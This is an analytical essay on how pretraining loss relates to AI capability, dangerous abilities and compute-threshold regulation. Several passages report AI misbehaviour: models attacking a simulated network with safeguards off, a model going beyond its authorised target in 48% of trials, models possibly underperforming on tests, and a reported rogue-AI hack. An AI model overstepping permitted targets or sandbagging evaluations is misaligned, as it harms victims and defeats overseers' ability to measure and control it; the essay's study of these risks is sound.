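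The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small test set makes each loss noisy, although much of the noise cancels when models are compared because they all predict the same tokens. A more serious possibility is that the models became better at this kind of code in particular. Ivanov links to a critique in which Ord argues that recent models train with more emphasis on code, so a test on code exaggerates their general improvement. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the held-out code, newer models might also predict it easily because it resembles what they would write.

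In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with different combinations of designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Because the training data differed, they compared the models by scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed dataset. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. If progress at OpenAI has a similar source, its curve reflects both better prediction in general and training data that increasingly resemble the test.

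Ivanov's results partly address this worry. Among the open-weight models he studied, losses on code, web text and other material were strongly correlated, and the yearly gain at fixed loss hardly depended on which of these he used to measure loss. But his sample did not include OpenAI's models, and a company could have changed its mixture of training data more sharply than the developers in his sample did.

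OpenAI also changed its tokenizer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, and OpenAI confirms that GPT-4o uses o200k, which has about 200,000. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the curve may not correct for this switch. If the larger vocabulary split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.958 per token instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement of about 5%. The switch could have made the plateau look flatter than it was, but it happened in 2024 and can't explain a break in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

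More data could distinguish between these explanations. Losses in bits per byte would remove most of the tokenizer's effect, and losses on prose would show whether the improvement extends beyond code. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. A much larger training run should appear there farther along the old curve, whereas better methods or better-matched data would lower the curve. The end date of each pretraining run would also help, because companies may release a model months later.

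### What reinforcement learning needs from the base model

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model already produces occasionally, so it can't simply replace pretraining. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all get the same reward, and the formula above gives no direction for changing the parameters. The table assumes 64 attempts per problem and training that multiplies the odds of success by 100.

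| Base model's success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 attempts | Success per attempt after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 1% | 47% | 50% |
| 5% | 96% | 84% |
| 50% | nearly 100% | 99% |

Raising a model's success rate from 0.1% to 1% would barely change its score on a benchmark that allows one attempt, but after training the same difference becomes 9% against 50%. The increase could come from a very small drop in loss. Making a correct solution ten times as probable takes a total drop of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which is 0.0023 nats per token in a 1,000-token solution. The extra benefit eventually shrinks, because a model that already succeeds half the time has less left to gain.

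More frequent successes also make training more informative. A pass-or-fail result has an entropy of 0.01 bits when the chance of success is 0.1% and 0.29 bits when it is 5%, so each attempt can give the stronger model about 25 times as much information. Pretraining, by contrast, gives the model feedback on every token.

Theorists of post-training call the underlying property coverage. Let P be the distribution of answers from an ideal solver and Q that of the base model. The base model covers an answer at level N if Q gives it at least 1/N of the probability that P does, in which case something like N times as many attempts will find it. A lower divergence guarantees better coverage:

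share of ideal answers not covered ≤ (D(P‖Q) + 1/e) / ln N

Here e is about 2.718, and D is the divergence over the whole answer. If answers have 1,000 tokens and the base model's divergence is 0.010 nats per token, D is 10 nats, and the model is guaranteed to cover at least 25% of ideal answers at a level of one million. Halving the divergence raises this guarantee to 61%. Actual coverage may be much higher, because D also counts differences in wording and variable names that don't affect whether an answer is right. Loss therefore only loosely predicts how much a base model can gain.

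Some researchers conclude that reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at things the base model could already do occasionally. That would still be a large gain for anyone who needs the right answer on the first attempt. Even within that limit, training on easier problems can let a model solve harder ones that the base model would almost never have solved. For example, a base model that gets each of ten steps right half the time solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If it first practises on single steps until it gets 95% of them right, it will solve the whole problem about 60% of the time.

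Whether a better base model gains more also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. Multiplying the odds of success by 100 adds 9 percentage points at a base rate of 0.1% and 79 at a base rate of 5%. It adds the same number of points to the capability index in both cases, because the index is built on the logarithm of the odds. Ivanov's equation assumes that progress outside the loss adds the same number of points at every loss, and it fitted his 19 models well. We would expect this if post-training multiplies the odds by a similar factor for weak and strong base models, but with so few models, a difference could easily go unnoticed.

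## How loss relates to dangerous abilities

Loss would be a useful warning sign if every model became capable of a given serious harm at roughly the same loss. This is most plausible for hacking, which depends on writing and understanding code. Knowledge about biological weapons takes up so little of the training data that a model could gain or lose it with no visible change in average loss. Persuasion and fake images depend even less on average loss.

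### Cyber attacks

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its office, management and research systems separate. Each model started on a computer with network access but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI did not plant a way in, gave the models only the goal, and switched off their safeguards. The table combines Zorz's times and costs with the run counts in EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

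| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's base model has a published loss of 0.761. If GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, lies on the trend that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted, its loss is about 0.79. Both models succeeded every time, so we can't tell from the success rate whether the lower loss helped. The newer model was nearly three times as fast, but better post-training could also explain the speedup.

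GPT-5.6 Sol presumably has a higher loss than either of the other two models, which would be consistent with a threshold somewhere above 0.79. But three models are too few to establish a threshold. Only one of them failed, and a measure unrelated to hacking would still have a one in three chance of ranking that model last. Release date also separates the models as well as loss does.

OpenAI also changed more than the base model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The jump was barely visible on broad measures of ability. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 61 on a general intelligence index, and Astra leads by only 2 points on a coding agent index.

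Other cyber tests show a large but uneven improvement between the same two models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates on FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, and on CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks. The last column shows how much the odds of success rose.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% | 10.5 |
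| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% | 2.4 |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% | |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% | 3.9 |

GPT-6 Astra's odds of success rose about four times as much on easy challenges as on medium ones. If the model had only moved up a single scale of ability, the odds should have risen by similar factors on tests that respond equally to ability. Some of the difference may be noise, but GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so even the difficulty labels don't match a single scale. Even someone who knew both models' losses exactly would have had trouble predicting this pattern.

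Any threshold also depends on the target and the attacker's resources. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Both weaknesses probably made the test easier. However, Zorz reports that AISI thinks better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. Whether a base model with a given loss succeeds might therefore depend on how alert the defenders are and whether a skilled human is helping it.

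Earlier results don't fill the gap. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier simulation, of a small and weakly defended network, in April 2026, but the model's published loss isn't comparable with OpenAI's figures. It would be better to run one test on many models from one company. For example, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Fable 5 have the same published loss, so any difference between their success rates on Zero Energy would have to come from something other than loss.

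Mowshowitz quotes a harsher objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's loss curve. Finding a threshold afterwards is much easier than predicting one, and only a prediction would help prevent harm.

Loss also doesn't measure what a model will do with its abilities. OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which is more capable at hacking, never did in these tests, but that offers little protection against a person who deliberately directs it at a victim.

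### Biological knowledge

Removing hazardous material from pretraining data directly tests whether a model's dangerous knowledge can be reduced while its general ability is maintained. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model was trained on the unfiltered data. For the filtered models, they removed pretraining documents that contained two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of all documents. In one version, they then used a classifier to restore harmless documents to the last 50 billion tokens.

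O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, close to the unfiltered model's 50%. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version with 1,076 questions in which the model is never shown the options together. Instead, they calculated the model's perplexity on each answer separately, corrected for length, and counted the answer with the lowest perplexity as its choice.

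On this second version, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They showed no clear decline in reading, physical common sense or general knowledge outside biology. So the loss on a few answers had changed enough to remove the ability to choose the right one, while the abilities that most benchmarks measure stayed about the same.

Such a change would barely affect the average loss. If hazardous biology made up one token in 10,000 of a test set, and filtering raised the loss on those tokens by 0.5 nats, the average would rise by 0.00005 nats. OpenAI's published loss fell by more than that on an average day, even in its slow years. OpenAI and Anthropic measured their published curves on their own code, which would contain almost none of this material.

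The filtered models also resisted relearning the knowledge better than models with other safeguards did, through 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a network's internal processing of harmful text. That protection quickly wore off after training on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which suggests that the models had kept the knowledge. A low score on a hazardous test can therefore mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that post-training has suppressed it, but only a lack of knowledge should produce a high loss on the relevant text in the base model.

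Filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could read the abstract. O'Brien has since argued that filtering alone is not enough for models with published weights and won't keep working as models become more capable. Biological risk therefore depends partly on what a model has memorised from a narrow slice of the data, and partly on how well it can understand and combine what it reads, a general ability that usually improves as average loss falls.

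More precise filtering can separate performance on one subject even further from the average. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For the same reduction in medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to other abilities. Filtering also had a stronger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model was as weak in medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute.

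If that factor stayed the same at larger scale, a filtered model trained with 10^25 FLOP would be only about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with 1.4 × 10^21. That is a long extrapolation, and medicine is a much larger subject than biological weapons, with far more text for a filter to find. But the experiment shows that a model can be much further along one curve than another.

Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, then trained models from scratch. They report a 33% reduction in harmful capability relative to guessing. A summary of the paper gives the scores as 33.7% before filtering and 30.8% after. Assuming four options per question,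 chance is 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, or a third. Performance on general knowledge, code and prose stayed about the same.

The two studies used different models, filters and tests, so their results are not directly comparable. Anthropic's baseline scored only slightly above guessing, which left little room for filtering to show an effect. Both studies also tested only answers to questions. Making a weapon also requires practical laboratory skill and materials, which WMDP-Bio does not measure.

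It is unclear how far dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and harmful uses, can be separated from general knowledge in leading models. Anthropic has tested a method called GRAM, which is meant to let a developer control access to dual-use knowledge. The tests measured next-token prediction instead of performance on real tasks, and Anthropic has not applied the method to any Claude model. It warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. For instance, a model good enough at ordinary virology may be able to work out some of what a filter removed.

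Filtering also makes it harder to compare different companies' models by loss. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weight model, but Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, complains that the large companies reveal very little about such work. Two models with the same average loss on the same public text could therefore differ greatly in how well they answer questions about dangerous pathogens, and a regulator who saw only that average could not detect the difference.

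### Models of proteins and DNA

Some biological models train on sequences of amino acids or DNA letters instead of text. Researchers can use them to estimate the effect of a mutation without any further training:

score = ln q(mutated sequence) − ln q(original sequence)

Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a model of natural sequences should give those mutations a low probability. But sequences can also be common for reasons unrelated to how well they work. For example, two variants of a protein may work equally well, but one may appear 100 times as often in databases because biologists have sequenced more of the species that carry it. A model that predicted the database perfectly would score that variant ln 100, or 4.6 nats, higher. A cruder model that ignored ancestry might correctly score the two variants equally.

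*Non-identifiability and the Blessings of Misspecification in Models of Molecular Fitness* (Weinstein, Amin and colleagues, 2022) argues that lower loss does not always help a model predict the effects of mutations. It helps at first, while the model is learning which changes break a protein, but can then hurt as the model learns more about evolutionary history and how the sequences were sampled. Meta's ESM-2 protein models show a similar pattern on ProteinGym, a collection of more than 200 laboratory experiments on mutations. Average performance peaked at 650 million parameters and was slightly lower at 3 billion and 15 billion, although the larger models were better at predicting protein sequences.

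The chemical models of Sagawa and Kojima show the same thing more directly, because they often became worse at predicting molecular properties as their pretraining loss fell. The loss on the test molecules fell too, so the worse predictions were probably not just due to differences between the training and test molecules.

Dangerous abilities also depend on the choice of training data. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model with up to 40 billion parameters, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. The model then predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses about as badly as guessing, although it did well on many other organisms. Its average loss over all of life was almost useless for judging its performance on the viruses of greatest concern. Dangerous use of a biological model may require a low loss on hazardous sequences, but that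 doesn't guarantee that the model can predict or design a biological effect.

### Persuasion

Persuasion depends on general language ability, but post-training can change it more than scale does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about political issues and measured how far their opinions moved. Across models, those trained with ten times the compute moved opinions about 1.6 percentage points further. Post-training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive.

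For a model that shifts opinions by 8 points, a 51% increase would add about 4 points. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gain would take roughly 350 times the compute. When a second model chose the most persuasive of several candidate replies, a small open model with 8 billion parameters could match a version of GPT-4o.

The change this requires is tiny when measured in nats. If a system always picks the best of n replies, the divergence between its output and the original model's is at most

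ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.57 nats for 12 replies. Spread over a 200-token reply, that is less than 0.01 nats per token. It leaves the base model's loss exactly where it was, because the network hasn't changed. As with the five decisive tokens in a program, a small change in the right place can have a large effect.

Post-training and prompting made models more persuasive largely by getting them to make more factual claims, but the methods that increased persuasion also made those claims less accurate. A model lowers its loss by predicting what people write, including their false claims, so loss does not distinguish an honest persuader from a dishonest one. A limit on general loss might slow the growth of persuasive ability from larger models, but it would not prevent gains from post-training and prompting, which take less compute.

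### Images, video and voices

A fake sexual image can seriously harm the person it depicts even if the model that made it can't count, plan or reason about physics. The picture has to look real and resemble the victim, so the harm depends on picture quality, which can become convincing long before a model is broadly competent. Even the largest Stable Diffusion 3 model, for example, failed most requests that specified where objects should go.

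Making a convincing fake picture is easier than many harmful tasks in text because a person can generate many pictures and pick the best. A person can tell at a glance which of 50 pictures looks real. If only one picture in 20 is convincing, there is a 92% chance that at least one of the 50 will be. Checking 50 proposed laboratory procedures would take expertise and time that most people don't have. The harm from images therefore depends on the best few outputs, while loss and most quality scores are averages over all of them.

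Dangerous abilities also depend on a narrow range of data. A model that has never seen nudity should be much worse at producing it, even if its average loss on photographs is low. A user can often add a missing subject to an open model with a fairly small amount of further training. Leaving out a subject or adding it later doesn't have to change a model's loss on text, and a model that only generates images has no text loss.

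Video is harder than still images because a face has to stay the same from frame to frame, but a short clip of someone talking needs little understanding of how objects collide. Voice fraud also needs little language ability from the model, since the fraudster can supply the words. In the speech models of Ramapuram and colleagues, sound quality levelled off before language did, so a model can produce a convincing voice well before it can sustain a conversation.

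### Which loss to watch

General text or code loss is most informative about abilities that combine many skills, such as breaking into a network or making use of a scientific paper. Even for these abilities, it can at best roughly indicate what the base model could become after post-training. Stored knowledge of biological threats is better measured by loss on carefully chosen text than by average loss, and the perplexity-scored version of WMDP-Bio suggests that this can work well. Neither general loss nor loss on selected text closely tracks a model's persuasiveness after targeted post-training or its ability to produce non-consensual sexual images.

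| Harm | Closest loss | What that loss leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | Code and technical text | Reinforcement learning, tools, defences |
| Recalled biological knowledge | Hazardous biology text | Material supplied in the prompt, laboratory skill |
| Use of supplied biology papers | General scientific text | Post-training, laboratory skill |
| Effects of mutations | Sequences of the organism concerned | The difference between common and functional |
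| Political persuasion | General text, weakly | Post-training, instructions, choice among replies |
| Fake sexual images | None across different designs | Realism, likeness, selection by the user |

Loss on a slice is harder to measure than average loss because the test text must be hazardous enough to reveal the ability, but publishing it would spread the information and let it leak into later training data. A government institute could hold the text privately and receive only each model's probabilities. It would have to compare the probabilities of right answers with those of plausible wrong ones, because a model can lower its loss on technical prose by learning the vocabulary alone.

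## Limits set in training compute

Regulators can't measure a model's loss before the model exists, but developers have to plan the compute for a training run in advance. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used that compute figure to identify the models that need closer attention. Each FLOP counts the same toward a compute threshold, whether it is used to learn to predict program code or video. A model can therefore cross the threshold even if very little of its training compute went toward the abilities that worry lawmakers most.

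### From compute to risk

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe the reasoning behind these thresholds as a chain of three correlations. More compute tends to lower the loss, a lower loss tends to make a model more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm, partly because more people will use and rely on it. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

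Errors accumulate along such a chain. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.9 and the errors were independent, compute and risk would have a correlation of 0.9^3, or 0.73, and differences in compute would account for 53% of the variation in risk. If each link had a correlation of 0.7, differences in compute would account for only 12%.

Mixing modalities weakens the links from training compute to loss, from loss to capability, and from capability to harm. Scaling exponents and loss floors differ between kinds of data, so the same compute lowers loss by different amounts. A drop in loss on text or code usually brings broader skills than an equal drop on pixels, because most of the loss on pixels comes from fine detail. The ability needed to cause harm also varies, since breaking into a network takes broad competence while a fake photograph only has to look real. The studies that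 Heim and Koessler cite for the first two links are mostly about language models, for which all three links are strongest.

### The rules in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act comes with two compute thresholds, and the lower one helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. Under European Commission guidance, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The company that puts such a model on the market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

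The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP because developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula 6 × N × E, that dataset would have about 17 trillion tokens. The same compute would train a model with 29 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, so the threshold doesn't correspond to any one size of model.

The Commission named those modalities because a model that can generate them is flexible enough for many distinct tasks. This doesn't imply that 10^23 FLOP produces as much ability in video as in text, and a video generator trained with that much compute can't write a program. The criterion is also only indicative. A model above the threshold may fall outside the definition if it can do only a narrow range of tasks, and a model below it may fall inside. The guidelines exclude, for example, models trained only to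 transcribe speech, play chess or model the weather, even with 10^24 FLOP. The transcription model is excluded because it does only one task, although it generates text and exceeds the compute threshold.

The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP matches or exceeds the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. The threshold covers all training compute, whatever the type of data. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. It has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Heim and Koessler note that the criteria include the model's input and output modalities.

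California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with a similar Illinois law and describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

| Rule | Threshold, FLOP | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23, for listed modalities | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | In force |
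| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | Evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety framework, transparency, incident reports | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Safety framework, incident reports | From January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |
| The same order, biological sequence data | 10^23 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked |

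President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the 10^26 threshold. It required companies to tell the government about planned training runs above that level, the security of the models' parameters, and the results of tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave. No developer had officially reported a model trained with that much compute by July 2024, so the order was aimed at future models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Under a June 2026 order, federal reviews of frontier models are now voluntary. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* describes a draft bill that would create federal oversight of advanced developers and temporarily override state laws on model development.

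The 2023 order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It was the only rule in the table whose threshold depended on the type of data. Heim and Koessler were unsure this made sense. Specialised biological tools need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them could apply to many developers. Data quality also matters much more for these tools, and there was little research on how they scale.

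Evo 2, the DNA model that did little better than guessing on human viruses, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, based on its 40 billion parameters and roughly 9 trillion DNA letters of training data. That is 20 times the order's biological threshold. A much smaller model trained on human viruses could be more dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

### Two models over the same threshold

Suppose two developers each train a model with 445 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens, which takes 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The first uses only text. The second uses one-tenth text and nine-tenths video, so it spends 2 × 10^24 FLOP on text. Both training runs use twice the compute set by the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

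If we first assume that video neither helps nor hinders a model in learning text, the corrected Chinchilla formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives each model's text loss. The table also includes a third model, trained only on text with slightly less compute than the threshold.

| Model | Total compute, FLOP | Text loss, nats per token | Compute a text-only model needs for that loss | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
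|---|---|---|---|---|
| All text | 2 × 10^25 | 1.90 | 2 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Nine-tenths video | 2 × 10^25 | 1.95 | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes |
| All text, smaller | 9 × 10^24 | 1.91 | 9 × 10^24 | No |

The model trained mostly on video is only as good at text as a text model trained with an eighth of the threshold compute. The smaller text model's ability at text corresponds to seven times that much compute, but the presumption does not apply to it. These losses are extrapolated far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, and current methods would do better, so the ratios are more informative than the losses.

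The presumption would be easier to defend if models learned a lot about language from video. The formula implies that each video token would have to be worth almost half a text token for the second model to match a text model trained with 10^25 FLOP.

The available evidence suggests that image and video data reduce text loss much less than text does. The extra compute that Wu and colleagues' mixed models needed implies that each image-text token replaced about 0.37 of a text token. Even that benefit probably came mostly from the words in the data, since blanking out the images hardly changed the loss on pure text. Unlabelled video also hardly changed the text loss of Tong and colleagues' models.

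Abilities can transfer even when the average loss does not change. For example, Wu and colleagues' image-trained models did better on spatial problems. But none of these experiments measured hacking or knowledge of biological weapons. Transfer may therefore justify some attention to the second model's visual and spatial abilities, but there is little reason to think it makes up for the text and code missing from its training.

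The Act has a remedy for one of the two errors in the table. The provider of the video-heavy model can notify the Commission and argue that the model lacks advanced capabilities, which takes some paperwork. The smaller text model gets no comparable scrutiny unless the Commission designates it.

Regulators could ask developers to report how much compute they used for each modality. This should be easy, because developers know what they trained on. The boundaries between modalities would be unclear, though. A screen recording of a programmer at work is video, but a model that learns to predict it well may have learned some programming.

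### Effective compute

Raw compute also doesn't reflect improvements in method. If a new method needs a third as much compute to reach a given performance, a run of 10^26 FLOP does as well as a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old method. The larger number is the new run's effective compute, the amount a reference method would have needed for the same result. The calculation is the same as for equivalent compute in speech and text.

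AI companies used this measure in their early safety policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests of dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and OpenAI's framework from the same year called for them after every twofold increase. Anthropic's October 2024 version kept the factor of four but measured it in areas relevant to risk. It also required new tests once six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

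OpenAI and Anthropic have both since moved away from training compute as the main trigger for testing. OpenAI's April 2025 policy revision instead lists the kinds of release that need testing, such as a new frontier model or an agent that substantially advances capability. The third version of Anthropic's policy, published in February 2026, is organised around regular risk reports.

However, effective compute depends on which measure of performance is chosen as the reference. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same effective compute if the reference is loss, but o3 has far more if the reference is the capability index. The video-heavy model in the example has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP measured by text loss, but would have at least ten times as much measured by video loss.

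Heim and Koessler suggest that a fixed basket of benchmarks might one day turn effective compute into something like GDP per capita for AI. Someone would have to decide how much weight to give video relative to code, as designers of mixed models do with text and image when they add the two losses together. Anthropic's 2024 wording partly avoided this weighting problem by counting only areas relevant to risk, but that requires knowing in advance which areas those are.

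Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute in regulation for now, because a developer can calculate it only after training, and an outsider can't check it without access to the model or to secrets about its training. These problems don't apply to a company deciding when to test its own models.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, the day Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude. IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, and some used considerably less. Citing a follow-up by McCandlish, backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

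Anthropic had earlier told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. The software developer Simon Willison quotes this correction.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that the word "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods of late 2026 are three times as efficient, both of which are guesses, a developer could now match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP.

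McCandlish concludes that compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people expected, because much of the recent gain came from better algorithms. As AI does more of the algorithm research, models could improve even faster without much larger training runs. McCandlish still considers compute essential to AI development but wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of single training runs.

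McCandlish also says that relying on 10^26 alone left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks this was a mistake. California's governor had vetoed a broader bill by Wiener before signing SB 53. Lowering the compute threshold would bring smaller models under a law, but not incidents that the law excludes for other reasons, such as a narrow definition of what a company must report.

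When Anthropic backed SB 53, it called the bill's training compute threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. Anthropic's wider proposal (2026) would require developers of covered models to test for a defined set of catastrophic risks, publish the results and answer to a government agency. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently, though it can't see its competitors' figures.

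David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes the change. In October 2026, he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November, he added that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the training compute of leading models, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. According to McCandlish's figures, published four days later, most of the year's Claude models were below that threshold or no more than ten times above it.

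Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and that the price of compute halves roughly every two years, so a training run of that size might now cost about $3 million. Many start-ups could afford that, but a law can exempt them by also setting a threshold for company size. SB 53 already reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

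Training with 10^25 FLOP today may also produce roughly the same ability as 10^26 FLOP did in 2023. Patel and Han found that better data and better designs each reduced the compute needed between 2019 and 2025. If those reductions multiply together and came at a steady rate, three years of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 7. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would then have to fall to about 1.5 × 10^25 to keep covering models of the same ability. Patel and Han measured the reductions in very small training runs, so their results support the direction of the change much better than the exact number.

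The disclosure raises a harder problem for international agreements, because many proposals depend on monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN describes one, Plan A, under which countries could safely publish advances in algorithms because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. If training a frontier model takes less compute than the planners assumed, a smaller, unmonitored cluster could be enough.

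### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a way to find models that deserve a closer look. They want regulators to then use tests of those models to decide what precautions to require. Other laws work this way too. The EU's Digital Services Act, for instance, requires online platforms to assess their systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users, without assuming that every such platform is harmful.

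Training compute is a practical basis for limits because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can check it. An Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^25 operations would take about 1,000 such chips running for a year, and a cloud company would notice a customer using that many without seeing the model or its data. Tests measure a model's abilities more directly, but they come later, cost more, and can miss an ability when there is an incentive for the developer to hide it or for the model to underperform.

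In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too unstable to support limits set in training compute. Ansari (*Beyond Training*, 2026) summarises two of her objections, that more compute doesn't reliably mean more risk and that thresholds don't account for what a model gains from extra computation during use. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker overlooks the modest role of thresholds in actual laws.

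Developers can also get round a threshold. Ansari lists four ways, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model that has already been trained, and using more compute for each answer. The last needs no extra training. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or makes many attempts. None of the three compute rules that Ansari compares, from the EU, the United States and Britain, imposes any duty based on compute used after training.

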